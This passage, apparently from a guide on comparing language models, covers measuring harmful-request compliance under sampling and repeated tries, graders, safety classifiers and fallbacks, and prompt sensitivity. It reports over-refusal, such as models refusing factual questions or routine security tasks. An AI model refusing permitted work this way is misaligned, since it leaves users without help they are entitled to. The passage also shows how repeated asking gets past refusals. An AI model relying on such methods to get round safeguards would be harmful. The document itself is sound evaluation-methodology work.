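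Evaluators can also tell every model that it has no tools and must answer from memory. This is easy and removes one source of confusion, but Yin and colleagues found that such instructions helped only a little. For a model like Opus 5, keeping thinking on at low effort is probably a better remedy. Anthropic reports that on most tasks this also performs better than turning thinking off, at a similar cost.

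### Adding a run with tools

To make claims about everyday use, an evaluator needs a second run with tools, and then has to deal with leaked answers and tools of uneven quality. Wang and colleagues recommend having all the models search a closed collection of documents with the same software. This keeps the answers out and makes the run repeatable, although a model may do worse than with its usual search engine.

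If the models must search the open web, the evaluator can block sites known to contain the answers and check the transcripts. Anthropic did both in the HLE test of Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every transcript for answers taken from pages about HLE, and Anthropic counted the confirmed cases as wrong. The transcript check can catch answers from sites the blocklist misses, such as an unknown forum where someone has just posted a copy. Outside evaluators often can't check transcripts, because commercial research agents return only a summary and a list of web addresses.

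Giving every model the same tools may be impossible. For example, Anthropic's tool for opening web pages is not available on Claude Opus 5, so the evaluator would have to supply a substitute. Adding search can also change which model answers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that safety checks on Opus 5 also cover search results and can pass a flagged exchange to Opus 4.8.

The second run should change only the tools. In the earlier version of the invented exam, A rose from 71% to 78% and B from 66% to 84% when both received tools and their recommended settings together. Suppose the evaluator adds tools but keeps the original settings, and A scores 74% and B 79%. Tools added 3 points for A and 13 for B, which was enough to put B ahead, and the recommended settings added another 4 and 5. The split between tools and settings might have been different if the evaluator had changed the settings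 first, because a higher token limit may help more when a model has search results to read.

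## Measuring how often models comply with harmful requests

The evaluator in the invented comparison called A safer than B because A complied with 8 of the 200 requests that a model should refuse and B complied with 18. Even at face value, the result is close, since the unpaired 95% interval for the 5-point gap runs from 0.2 to 9.8 points. The evaluator also sent each request only once, at temperature zero. This is a bigger limitation for a compliance rate than for an exam score, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking until the model gives one.

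### What one greedy answer measures

One greedy answer shows whether choosing the most likely token at each step leads to a refusal, but it doesn't show how often users get a harmful answer. For example, a model might start its answer to a harmful request with either "Sorry", after which it always refuses, or "Here", after which it always complies. If the probabilities at temperature 1 are 97% for "Sorry" and 3% for "Here", greedy decoding picks "Sorry" every time and the evaluator records a refusal. The evaluator would record the same refusal if the probabilities were 51% and 49%.

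How often a model complies with harmful requests depends on the temperature at which the product runs. If a response has only two possible openings, sampling at temperature T raises the temperature-1 odds between them to the power 1/T. Odds of 3 to 97 for the harmful opening at temperature 1 become about 1 to 1,000 at temperature 0.5, so the chance of a harmful answer falls from 3% to 0.1%. An evaluator who wants to know what users will get should sample at the product's temperature.

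*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a real case in which automatic filters and human reviewers both rated a model's greedy answer to a request as safe, but 3 of 16 sampled answers to the same request were harmful. The researchers chose this request because it behaved that way, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### Compliance over repeated tries

If a model has a chance p of complying on each try, its chance of complying at least once in n tries is

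1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose both models always comply with the requests they complied with at temperature zero, which were 8 of 200 for A and 18 of 200 for B. A also has a 2% chance, on each try, of complying with each of 100 requests it refused, and it never complies with the rest. B never complies with a request it refused. After 50 tries at each request, A has complied at least once with 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, of those 100 requests. Adding the original 8 gives about 72 of 200, while B is still at 18.

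| Tries per request | Requests A has complied with (expected) | Requests B has complied with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 19 | 18 |
| 10 | 26 | 18 |
| 50 | 72 | 18 |
| 100 | 95 | 18 |

A looks safer to someone who asks once, and B looks safer from the sixth try onwards.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and that p stays the same. This is roughly true when each try is a new conversation with the same wording and settings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula may not describe an attacker who adapts after each refusal. The formula also leaves out anything the provider does about a customer who keeps asking, such as closing the account.

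The evaluator also can't apply the formula to an average over different requests. A model that has a 2% chance of complying with each of 100 requests gives two harmful answers per round on average, and so does a model that always complies with two of the requests and always refuses the other 98. After 50 rounds, the first model will have complied at least once with about 64 requests, and the second with two. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to repeat each request and record its results separately.

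Repeating a request can't prove that a model has no chance of complying with it. If a model refuses 50 times out of 50, its chance of complying could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, because a model with that chance would refuse all 50 times in about 5% of such tests (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a chance of 2% or more with the same confidence takes about 150 refusals in a row.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated sampling matters for five fairly small open models. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests and collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1 for each request. A grading model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

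| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The rates of 1.6% and 1.0% are five and three of the 313 requests, so the greedy test separated Llama-3.1-8B from Phi-4 by only two requests, although the larger test found a gap of 47 points. Greedy decoding did put the models in the right order, except for a tie between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen up to about 1,000 samples per request and to more after that, so which of the two looked safer depended on the number of samples.

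With so many tries, a grader with a tiny error rate could wrongly flag many requests. If it mistook one refusal in 10,000 for a harmful answer, it would flag 63% of requests even if the model never complied. But the grader found no harmful answer to 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate must have been lower than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's refusals. At the same error rate on Llama-3.1-8B, the grader would wrongly flag at most 18% of requests, far below the 74% observed.

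Few attackers would ask 10,000 times, but a popular service receives far more requests. If a million requests a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the service gives one such answer a day on average.

Sampling 10,000 answers to 313 requests takes over three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that complies more often, then corrected for the alteration by giving each answer the weight

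probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the altered copy

If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a commercial model.

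### How often the label changes between runs

In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of requests whose label changed at least once among the five runs at one temperature.

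| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | Flip rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Some of the flips at temperature zero come from the server, where rounding and batching can change a model's answer. Others came from the grader, Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Qwen2.5-7B gave identical answers in all five greedy runs for 154 requests, but Haiku's labels still varied for 9 of those requests. If Haiku were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips. On Llama's identical answers, Haiku was inconsistent for only 1 request in 643. An evaluator can measure the grader's inconsistency for any model by sending it the same answers twice.

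Larsen also reports that a single answer misclassifies about 7.6% of requests. This figure covers only Llama-3.1-8B and compares one answer, drawn at random from all four temperatures, with the majority label of all 20 answers, so it is not the error rate of a greedy test. When Larsen compared single answers with the majority at the same temperature, the error was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. The 1.3% means that one greedy run is a good predictor of other greedy runs, but it is not evidence about what users get with sampling.

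The compliance rate can stay the same even when individual labels change, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. In Larsen's tests, compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, possibly because some answers had become too incoherent to help anyone. One study can therefore find that temperature hardly affects the average compliance rate, while another finds that it greatly affects how many requests a model will eventually comply with.

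*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that greedy answers were adequate for testing whether a score computed inside a model predicts which harmful requests succeed, but poor for comparing models. On one model, the measure of the score's predictive accuracy was 0.220 with greedy labels and 0.206 with success probabilities estimated from five samples at temperature 1 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing), so the conclusion didn't depend on the greedy run. When comparing models, however, using one answer per request largely hid real differences between them. In single greedy runs, the three models did not all produce the same outcome on 64% of requests, but sampling noise alone would produce about 85% of that disagreement. When a request counted as successful if any of five samples succeeded, the disagreement was 81%, compared with 29% expected from noise.

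Stability also varies with the kind of request. In Larsen's data, a request counts as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. If most of a model's flips involve song lyrics, its flip rate is little evidence of whether it would help with violence, so evaluators should report both rates by topic.

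### How graders and token limits change the label

Measuring how often models comply requires a definition of compliance. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of 440 requests on 44 topics, counts an answer as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it begins with an apology or a warning. An answer that begins with "Sure" but offers no real help counts as a refusal. The grader therefore has to read the whole answer.

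How to count partial answers is a separate choice. Using three labels, Larsen found that the label changed across the 20 runs for 24.9% of requests. The figure fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

Keyword matching, an older method that takes less computation, counts an answer as compliance if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the results of eight published attacks on three open models. One attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to keyword matching and on 2.7% according to a grading model that judged how specific and convincing each answer was. They read the 50 selected answers from one target model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

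Sampling more answers per request makes grader errors matter more, because a request counts as a success if the grader is wrong about any one of its answers. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording and graded the answers with keyword matching and with a grading model. With one answer per request at temperature 0.8, both methods found no compliance. With 100 answers per request, keyword matching reported compliance on 100% of requests and the grading model on 50%. Some of the answers behind these figures were incoherent or unrelated to the request. A grader that errs on 1% of refusals would flag 63% of requests after 100 tries, even if the model refused every time, so an evaluator should have people check a sample of the answers that the grader calls harmful.

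Token limits introduce a different kind of error. A model may begin with background and warnings and reach the limit before the harmful part. The grader will probably label the truncated answer a refusal, so a low limit can make a wordier model look safer. Suppose the grader counts 8 harmful answers from model A and 18 from model B, but the limit cut off 15 of the answers labeled refusals for A and 2 for B. A's true count could be anywhere from 8 to 23 and B's from 18 to 20, so the evaluator could not tell which model complied more often.

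*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) cites HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, as evidence that the length of the generated answer affects how often attacks succeed. Researchers still had no common standard for length in 2025. Some gave the grader a fixed number of tokens, and others had the model generate a fixed number. The paper recommends judging the full answer, up to where the model stops by itself, because that is closest to what a chatbot user would see.

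Two graders can give an empty answer opposite labels. If a reasoning model reaches its token limit while still thinking, keyword matching finds no refusal phrase and records compliance, while a grading model finds no harmful content and will probably record a refusal. Neither label is justified, because the model had not yet answered. The evaluator should count truncated and empty answers separately and rerun those requests with a higher limit.

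### Refusals by the model and refusals by the service

A request can also fail because the provider's software blocks it. Several current Claude models run with safety classifiers, which are automatic checks that trigger the stop reason "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, these classifiers can decline a request before the model answers, which leaves the response empty, or partway through the answer. A developer can configure a fallback that sends the declined request to another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which may answer it.

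Suppose an evaluator sends the 200 harmful requests to such a service. The classifiers block 40, and the model complies with 8 of the other 160. The service has complied with 4% of all requests, and the model with 5% of those the classifiers let through. Nobody knows how the model would have responded to the 40 blocked requests, which may well be the most dangerous. If the service instead sends those 40 to a fallback model that complies with 6, the service's rate rises to 7%. A harness that saves only the requested model's name will attribute all 14 harmful answers to that model.

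A developer's claim that its model is safer than another's could refer to the compliance rate of the service, including its classifiers, or of the model alone. The service's rate is the relevant one for claims about what customers can get today. The model's own rate shows what would happen if someone got past the classifiers or the provider removed them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same specifications, but only Fable 5 has the classifiers. Testing both on the same requests would be a good way to measure what the classifiers add, though Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only through a restricted programme.

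The classifiers can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic updated the biology classifier for its Fable models on 6 August 2026, so the same biology request may have had different outcomes before and after that date. The evaluator should therefore record the date of every run.

Fallbacks can also keep repeated tries from being independent. After a conversation falls back, Anthropic's API can send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The API identifies a conversation by its opening content, so 50 identical requests might count as the same conversation. If the first one fell back, most of the other 49 might never reach the requested model. An evaluator who wants to measure one model should leave fallbacks off.

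Saving only the text of each answer loses most of this information. The table lists the possible outcomes and how to label them.

| What the harness receives | Possible mistake | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| Text in which the model declines | Keyword matching misses unusual wording | Refusal by the model |
| No text, stop reason "refusal" | Keyword matching counts it as compliance | Refusal by the classifier |
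| Some text, then stop reason "refusal" | The grader judges an unfinished answer | Stopped by the classifier partway |
| A 400 error | The harness drops the request from the total | Blocked by an input check |
| An answer from another model | The requested model gets the blame or credit | Answer by the fallback model |
| An answer that reached the token limit | The grader counts it as a refusal | Truncated |

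Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text when a classifier stops an answer midway. That is sensible in a product, but an evaluator should keep the text, because a user watching the answer appear may already have read something harmful.

The log should contain the requested model, the model that answered, the stop reason, the refusal category and the date. The category matters because Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about the stop reason. One page describes refusals written by the model as ordinary text responses, whereas the *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* states that such refusals also carry the stop reason "refusal". The category names the policy area that triggered a classifier, but it can be blank.

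The evaluator should also save the complete response. *Fallbacks*, part of UK AISI's documentation for its testing software, Inspect, states that the API doesn't report a refusal category once a fallback model has answered, but Anthropic's documentation shows the category in a marker inside the response. The evaluator can check the saved response to see which is right.

Classifier refusals affect capability scores too. By default, Inspect scores a refused task, usually as zero, the same as a failed attempt. A capable model behind a strict classifier would therefore score poorly on a test of hacking skills. Inspect has an option to mark refused tasks as errors instead. Even an ordinary exam may trigger a refusal if its prompt makes the model fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer, because one of Anthropic's refusal categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning.

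### The cross-evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both used public APIs and relaxed some external safeguards for the other's tests. The results therefore reflect the behavior of the models themselves more than that of products such as ChatGPT or the Claude app.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested the same Claude models under different settings. OpenAI (2025) mostly ran Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with reasoning on, and labelled the additional runs without it. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, ran the Claude models without extended thinking in their main test. Combining the two reports would therefore mean comparing different configurations of the same models. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, partly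 because each knew its own models better.

Turning reasoning on did not always make a model safer. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to tutor students in mathematics without revealing the answer, while simulated users tried to talk it out of this rule. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. That comparison alone can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models differ, but OpenAI also reports that Claude models did better in one scenario with reasoning off than on. An evaluator who fixes reasoning effort for the capability test should therefore use the same effort in the refusal test, and not assume that more reasoning lowers the compliance rate.

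OpenAI took 60 prohibited questions, put each in about 20 different forms, and reported how well each model did on the most harmful tenth of the attempts. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this gap came from the automatic grader, which tended to mark polite redirections as compliance. The Claude models redirected users more often. Scoring only the most harmful tenth probably made the problem larger, because answers that the grader wrongly marks as harmful end up in that tenth. The weaker results of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 held up after the same review.

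Bowman and colleagues used a Claude-based program to hold about 1,250 long simulated conversations with each model, and Claude Opus 4 graded them without being told which model it was grading. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers expected, usually when asked directly. Some requests succeeded only after several retries, so a test that tried each request only once would have missed them. The system prompts encouraged cooperation, and the researchers chose extreme scenarios, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary users get harmful help.

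### Refusing too much

Models in the cross-evaluation sometimes refused for reasons other than harm. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, apparently because they were unsure of the answer. That rate measures caution about facts, not willingness to help with a crime. On one set of short questions, OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, and they got more right and many more wrong than the Claude models did. When the Claude models did answer, their ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's. OpenAI notes that such questions are almost trivial for current models with browsing turned on.

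A low compliance rate on harmful requests can also come from a model that refuses too much. A program that answered every message with "no" would have a compliance rate of 0%. So would a model too weak to understand the requests, and OpenAI suspected that Claude resisted some attacks for that reason. To detect this, the evaluator needs a second set of requests that sound similar but are harmless, such as a question about how to remove a virus from one's own computer. Suppose A and B give these results:

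| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests | 8 of 200 (4%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Refused harmless requests | 50 of 200 (25%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

A's lower compliance rate may now reflect a general tendency to refuse. A hospital or a security company might reasonably choose B and add its own safeguards. Truncated answers, classifier refusals and grader errors can distort the second row as much as the first, so the evaluator should log and check both in the same way.

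People also disagree about which requests models should refuse. Xie and colleagues include legal advice among their 44 topics because some developers consider it too risky and others allow it. Of the more than 50 models they tested, only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused such requests. Counting every legal answer as a safety failure would penalise nearly every model for a choice many users would welcome. Reporting results by topic lets readers exclude the topics they consider harmless.

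Bowman and colleagues looked for excessive refusals in their simulated conversations and found few. The grader gave high scores for excessive refusal in about 4% of o3's conversations and under 1% of Sonnet 4's. Most of these refusals involved harmless work in fields such as cybersecurity. In one case, o3 was acting as a security assistant with command-line tools and refused routine tasks such as reviewing a document.

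Tests in which models can act through tools need their own measurements, because a refusal rate from chat covers only what a model writes. The grader has to examine the tool calls, since a model could carry out part of a harmful task before declining the rest. Repeated runs could follow the design of OpenAI's tests of deceptive behaviour, which put each model through 13 simulated work environments 100 times each. A few environments could dominate the average, so OpenAI also reported how many had a deception rate of exactly zero, below 5% and below 50%. The same breakdown for A and B would separate the requests that a model never complied with from those it complied with once in 50 tries.

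## Testing other settings and reporting the comparison

To find out whether A's lead depends on the settings, the evaluator can start from the baseline (temperature 0, 4,096 tokens, no tools, the original prompt), change one setting, run both models again, and restore that setting before changing the next. Any shift in the gap then comes from the changed setting or from chance. Suppose the evaluator tries four changes, keeping reasoning effort at medium throughout, and gets these results:

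| Invented results | A, exam | B, exam | A's lead | A, harmful requests | B, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71% | 66% | 5 points | 4% | 9% |
| Provider's default temperature | 70% | 66% | 4 points | 5% | 9% |
| Limit of 32,000 tokens | 72% | 73% | −1 point | 8% | 10% |
| Web search and code execution | 74% | 79% | −5 points | 4% | 10% |
| Reworded prompt | 70% | 67% | 3 points | 6% | 8% |

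Changing the temperature or the wording hardly affects A's exam lead, but raising the token limit or adding tools removes it. A's compliance rate doubles with the higher limit, because the grader had labelled some unfinished answers as refusals. A still complies less often than B in every row, but these rates are averages over all tries. At the default temperature, each model complies at least once in five tries with 18 of the 200 requests, so A isn't safer against someone who asks five times.

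Adding tools usually changes the prompt, because the harness has to explain them. *MemToC* (2026), a test of what models do when a tool contradicts their own knowledge, removed one sentence telling the model it couldn't call the tool again. The model then followed correct tool results 9.3 percentage points less often. An evaluator who adds tools should therefore give both models the same tool instructions and publish them.

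Changing one setting at a time can't show how settings work together. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 conditions, so the evaluator might cross only the two that removed A's lead:

| A's lead (scores of A and B) | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 5 points (71%, 66%) | −5 points (74%, 79%) |
| 32,000 tokens | −1 point (72%, 73%) | −6 points (77%, 83%) |

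If the two effects added together, A's lead with both changes would be 5 − 6 − 10 = −11 points. It is −6 because raising the limit reduces A's lead by 6 points without tools but by only 1 point with them. Perhaps B runs code instead of writing out long calculations, so it reaches the limit less often. Comparing the share of truncated answers in each condition would test this explanation.

This shortcut can miss two settings that matter only in combination. Reasoning effort hardly changed GPT-6 Astra's score in one ARC-AGI-3 harness but greatly changed it in the other. Evaluators should therefore also test combinations of settings they have good reason to think are linked, such as effort and the token limit. For larger designs, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, argue for explicit statistical models of benchmark results.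 They use generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate the effects of language models, settings and questions together.

### What the extra conditions cost

Testing two models under five conditions, with 700 items and five repeats, takes 5 × 2 × 700 × 5 = 35,000 responses. At medium effort, A averaged 1,200 tokens per response at $20 per million tokens, and B averaged 2,400 at $5. If those averages held across all conditions, the output would cost about $630, before input, searches and grading. Many evaluators could afford that. If the responses were 20 times as long, the output would cost about $12,600.

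The evaluator can keep the full baseline, which takes 7,000 responses, and collect fewer responses under the other four conditions. The table compares four plans, assuming that half the variance in a single run comes from random variation in answers to the same question. The 140-item subset has 100 exam questions and 40 harmful requests.

| Plan for the four changed conditions | Total responses, with baseline | Standard error of A's exam lead in each changed condition |
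|---|---|---|
| All 700 items, five repeats | 35,000 | 1.7 points |
| All 700 items, one run | 12,600 | 2.1 points |
| 140 items, five repeats | 12,600 | 3.7 points |
| 140 items, one run | 8,120 | 4.8 points |

Dropping the repeats saves as many responses as dropping four fifths of the items, but loses much less precision. With a standard error of 3.7 points, the 95% interval extends about 7 points on either side, so a 5-point lead would not rule out a tie. Repeats add even less precision at temperature zero, because most of them return the same answer.

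Harmful requests are worth repeating because a model may comply with some of them only occasionally. A sensible compromise is to run the exam once in each changed condition and send each harmful request five times. That takes 19,000 responses, and the extra condition with both tools and 32,000 tokens brings the total to 22,000. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to begin with small runs, which can expose a bug before they pay for the full test.

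### Identical prompts can favour one model

The wording of a prompt can change a ranking too, even when both models receive the same words. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave 13 recent models 100 short tasks that each required an answer with an exact number of words. They used no system prompt, ran every version three times and changed only the wording of the length instruction. The table shows results for 11 of the models, excluding the two from Google.

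| Instruction, where N is the required number | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

When the researchers ran the plain instruction again in a later experiment, the figure was 49.2%, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain a fall of 20 points. Instructions without a negative can also lower the success rate. In a test of nine models, the plain instruction succeeded 54.9% of the time, but "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" succeeded only 36.7% of the time.

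The order of the models changed as well. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved into first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Among pairs of models whose scores differed under both wordings, 24.1% swapped order. Zhan and colleagues ran nine of the 13 models at temperature 0.2 and the rest with whatever settings their endpoints accepted. That doesn't affect comparisons of wordings within a model, but differences between models could partly reflect their settings.

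In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to whole questions without changing the correct answers. They introduced typing errors, put stray characters around the prompt, added irrelevant context, or had a model paraphrase the question. The figures below are the drop in score, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

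| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Stray characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A template with a few stray characters could therefore lower Llama 3.1 8B's score by over 20 points and GPT-5's by almost nothing, even though both received the same text. A single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes are probably noise, because Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once. Choosing the worst of several variants also exaggerates the drops. GPT-5's scores might be steadier if it were allowed to reason for longer.

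Other evidence suggests that the wording around an ordinary exam question hardly affects strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with no system prompt, with an expert persona and with a restricted answer format. The prompt made no statistically significant difference to any model's overall score. A real difference can fail to reach significance, so the study also tested for equivalence and found that the prompts changed the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by less than 2 points. Both models scored about 98%, which leaves little room for a better prompt to help, but the smaller models showed no significant effect either.

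Wording may matter most when following the instruction is itself the task, as when a model has to count words. It probably matters less for an exam question with one correct letter. This would make the studies easier to reconcile, but it is only a plausible reading of a few studies, so evaluators should still try a second wording on their own questions.

The answer format also needs checking, because models can be biased toward certain letters. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Zheng and colleagues in which LLaMA-30B chose option A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, although the correct answers were evenly spread. GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased toward C. These are old models, but an evaluator who is already repeating questions can take the precaution without extra runs by rotating the options so that the correct answer appears in each position equally often.

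Using several prompts for every model is an old idea. Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, wrote 8 to 18 templates per task and proposed a score that penalises models whose results vary between templates. Publishing the average and the worst result separately is probably clearer, since readers differ in how much they value consistency. Using more prompts needn't take much more computation. Didenko and colleagues describe a method called PromptEval, which estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates with the computation needed to test two. Scores within a subject varied by about 10% between the best and worst template, but rankings averaged over subjects stayed largely the same.

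### What to claim when the order changes

The evaluator should decide how to interpret the results before seeing them. In the rule below, a lead is clear if its paired 95% interval excludes zero.

| Result in the planned conditions | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|
| A leads clearly in every condition | A scored higher in all the settings tested, with the smallest and largest lead |
| A leads clearly in the baseline and most other conditions, and the rest are too close to call | A scored higher in the baseline, with the conditions in which its lead was unclear |
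| Each model leads clearly in at least one condition | Neither model is better overall, with the conditions in which each one leads |
| Anything else | The test didn't separate the models reliably, with the lead in each condition |

The invented results fall under the third row. If the standard error is 2.1 points throughout, A's baseline lead and B's lead with tools each have an interval of 0.8 to 9.2 points. B's 1-point lead at 32,000 tokens is too small to show which model is better at that setting.

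Counting wins would be a worse rule. Model A leads in three of the five conditions, but the evaluator could make that four of six by adding another rewording, or three of six by adding another set of tools.

The rule requires a clear reversal because small leads can change sign by chance. If A's true lead were 2 points in every condition, B would still come out ahead about 17% of the time in any given condition, and about 60% of the time in at least one of the five if the results were independent. Using the same questions throughout makes the results more alike, but a reversal of a point or two is still weak evidence. An unexpected clear reversal is worth checking with a second run on new questions.

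A study that can't support a ranking may still support a broader finding. *MemToC* measured how often models stuck to their own answer when a tool gave a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked first with one wording of the question and last with another, so the paper draws conclusions about the direction of effects, not about which model ranks first. In Didenko and colleagues' test of cultural values, by contrast, scores moved by more than 20% of the scale between roles, topics and languages, but the order of the models held, so the ranking was safer to report than any single score.

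An evaluator who chooses which condition to report after seeing the results can mistake noise for a real difference, even without any bad intent. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and the evaluator reports whichever of five conditions is most favourable to A. If A's measured lead has a standard error of 2.1 points in each condition and the errors are independent, the reported lead would average 2.4 points. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults was enough to change the leaderboard.

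The remedy is preregistration, writing down the plan before collecting the data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. The International Network even recommends that evaluators draft and approve the results report before they start work on the model. For the exam, a dated public file would be enough if it named the baseline, the four changes, the number of repeats and the rule above. The evaluator can still add a condition later, but should label it as exploratory and confirm any surprising result on fresh questions.

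### What to report, and why

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know what the evaluator sent to the models and what the models returned. Each item below addresses a doubt that a careful reader might otherwise have.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and endpoint | One name can cover several systems, with different accuracy |
| Dates of the runs | Providers change models, servers and classifiers without renaming them |
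| Settings sent, and evidence that they took effect | Some services ignore or remove a temperature |
| Reasoning effort and average output tokens | "High" means something different for each developer |
| Token limit, and share of answers truncated for each model | A shared limit may cut off one model far more often |
| Tools, harness and any context management | These can matter more than the gap between models |
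| Full prompts, including the system prompt and answer format | The wording may suit one model better |
| Safeguards and fallback models | A classifier or another model may have produced the outcome |
| Number of runs, and how the evaluator combined them | An average and a best-of-five answer different questions |
| Paired intervals and results for every item | Readers can't work out the error of a lead from two totals |
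| Grader, its version and its agreement with people | Grading errors can differ between models |
| Conditions the evaluator tried and discarded | Readers need to know whether the result was the best of many |

Official guidance covers much of this list. NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark supports. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how the draft treats sensitivity analyses, item-level results and transcripts. The draft also notes that a statistical analysis may leave out variation from the prompt format. An interval that is correct for one prompt can therefore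 be too narrow for a claim about any reasonable prompt.

The researchers who wrote the comment want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, while the draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran each task five times in their own tests of 14 models and found that agents which coped well with technical failures could still fail when someone reworded an instruction. The draft's position is reasonable for an exam score, because new questions usually add more precision than repeats do. But an agent's consistency matters in its own right to anyone who will leave it to work unsupervised, and only repeats can measure that consistency.

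The International Network's guide calls for more detailed records, including the provider, the version of the evaluation code, the safeguards in place, the discarded settings and full logs from both the model and the grader. It doesn't call for evidence that the provider applied each setting, or for the share of truncated answers, although either could reverse the result of the invented exam. It also gives no advice on what an evaluator with little money should prioritise. Saving every request and response, with stop reasons and dates, is a good first choice because the evaluator can later calculate many of the other items from those files.

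The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of dangerous-capability tests covered seven companies, of which only Anthropic and OpenAI stated that they had tested versions of their models without safety training or other mitigations. Readers of the other companies' results couldn't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it refused the task.

### The methods sentence, rewritten

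The invented paper's original sentence was "All models were evaluated under identical settings at temperature 0 without tools." A full and accurate version might read:

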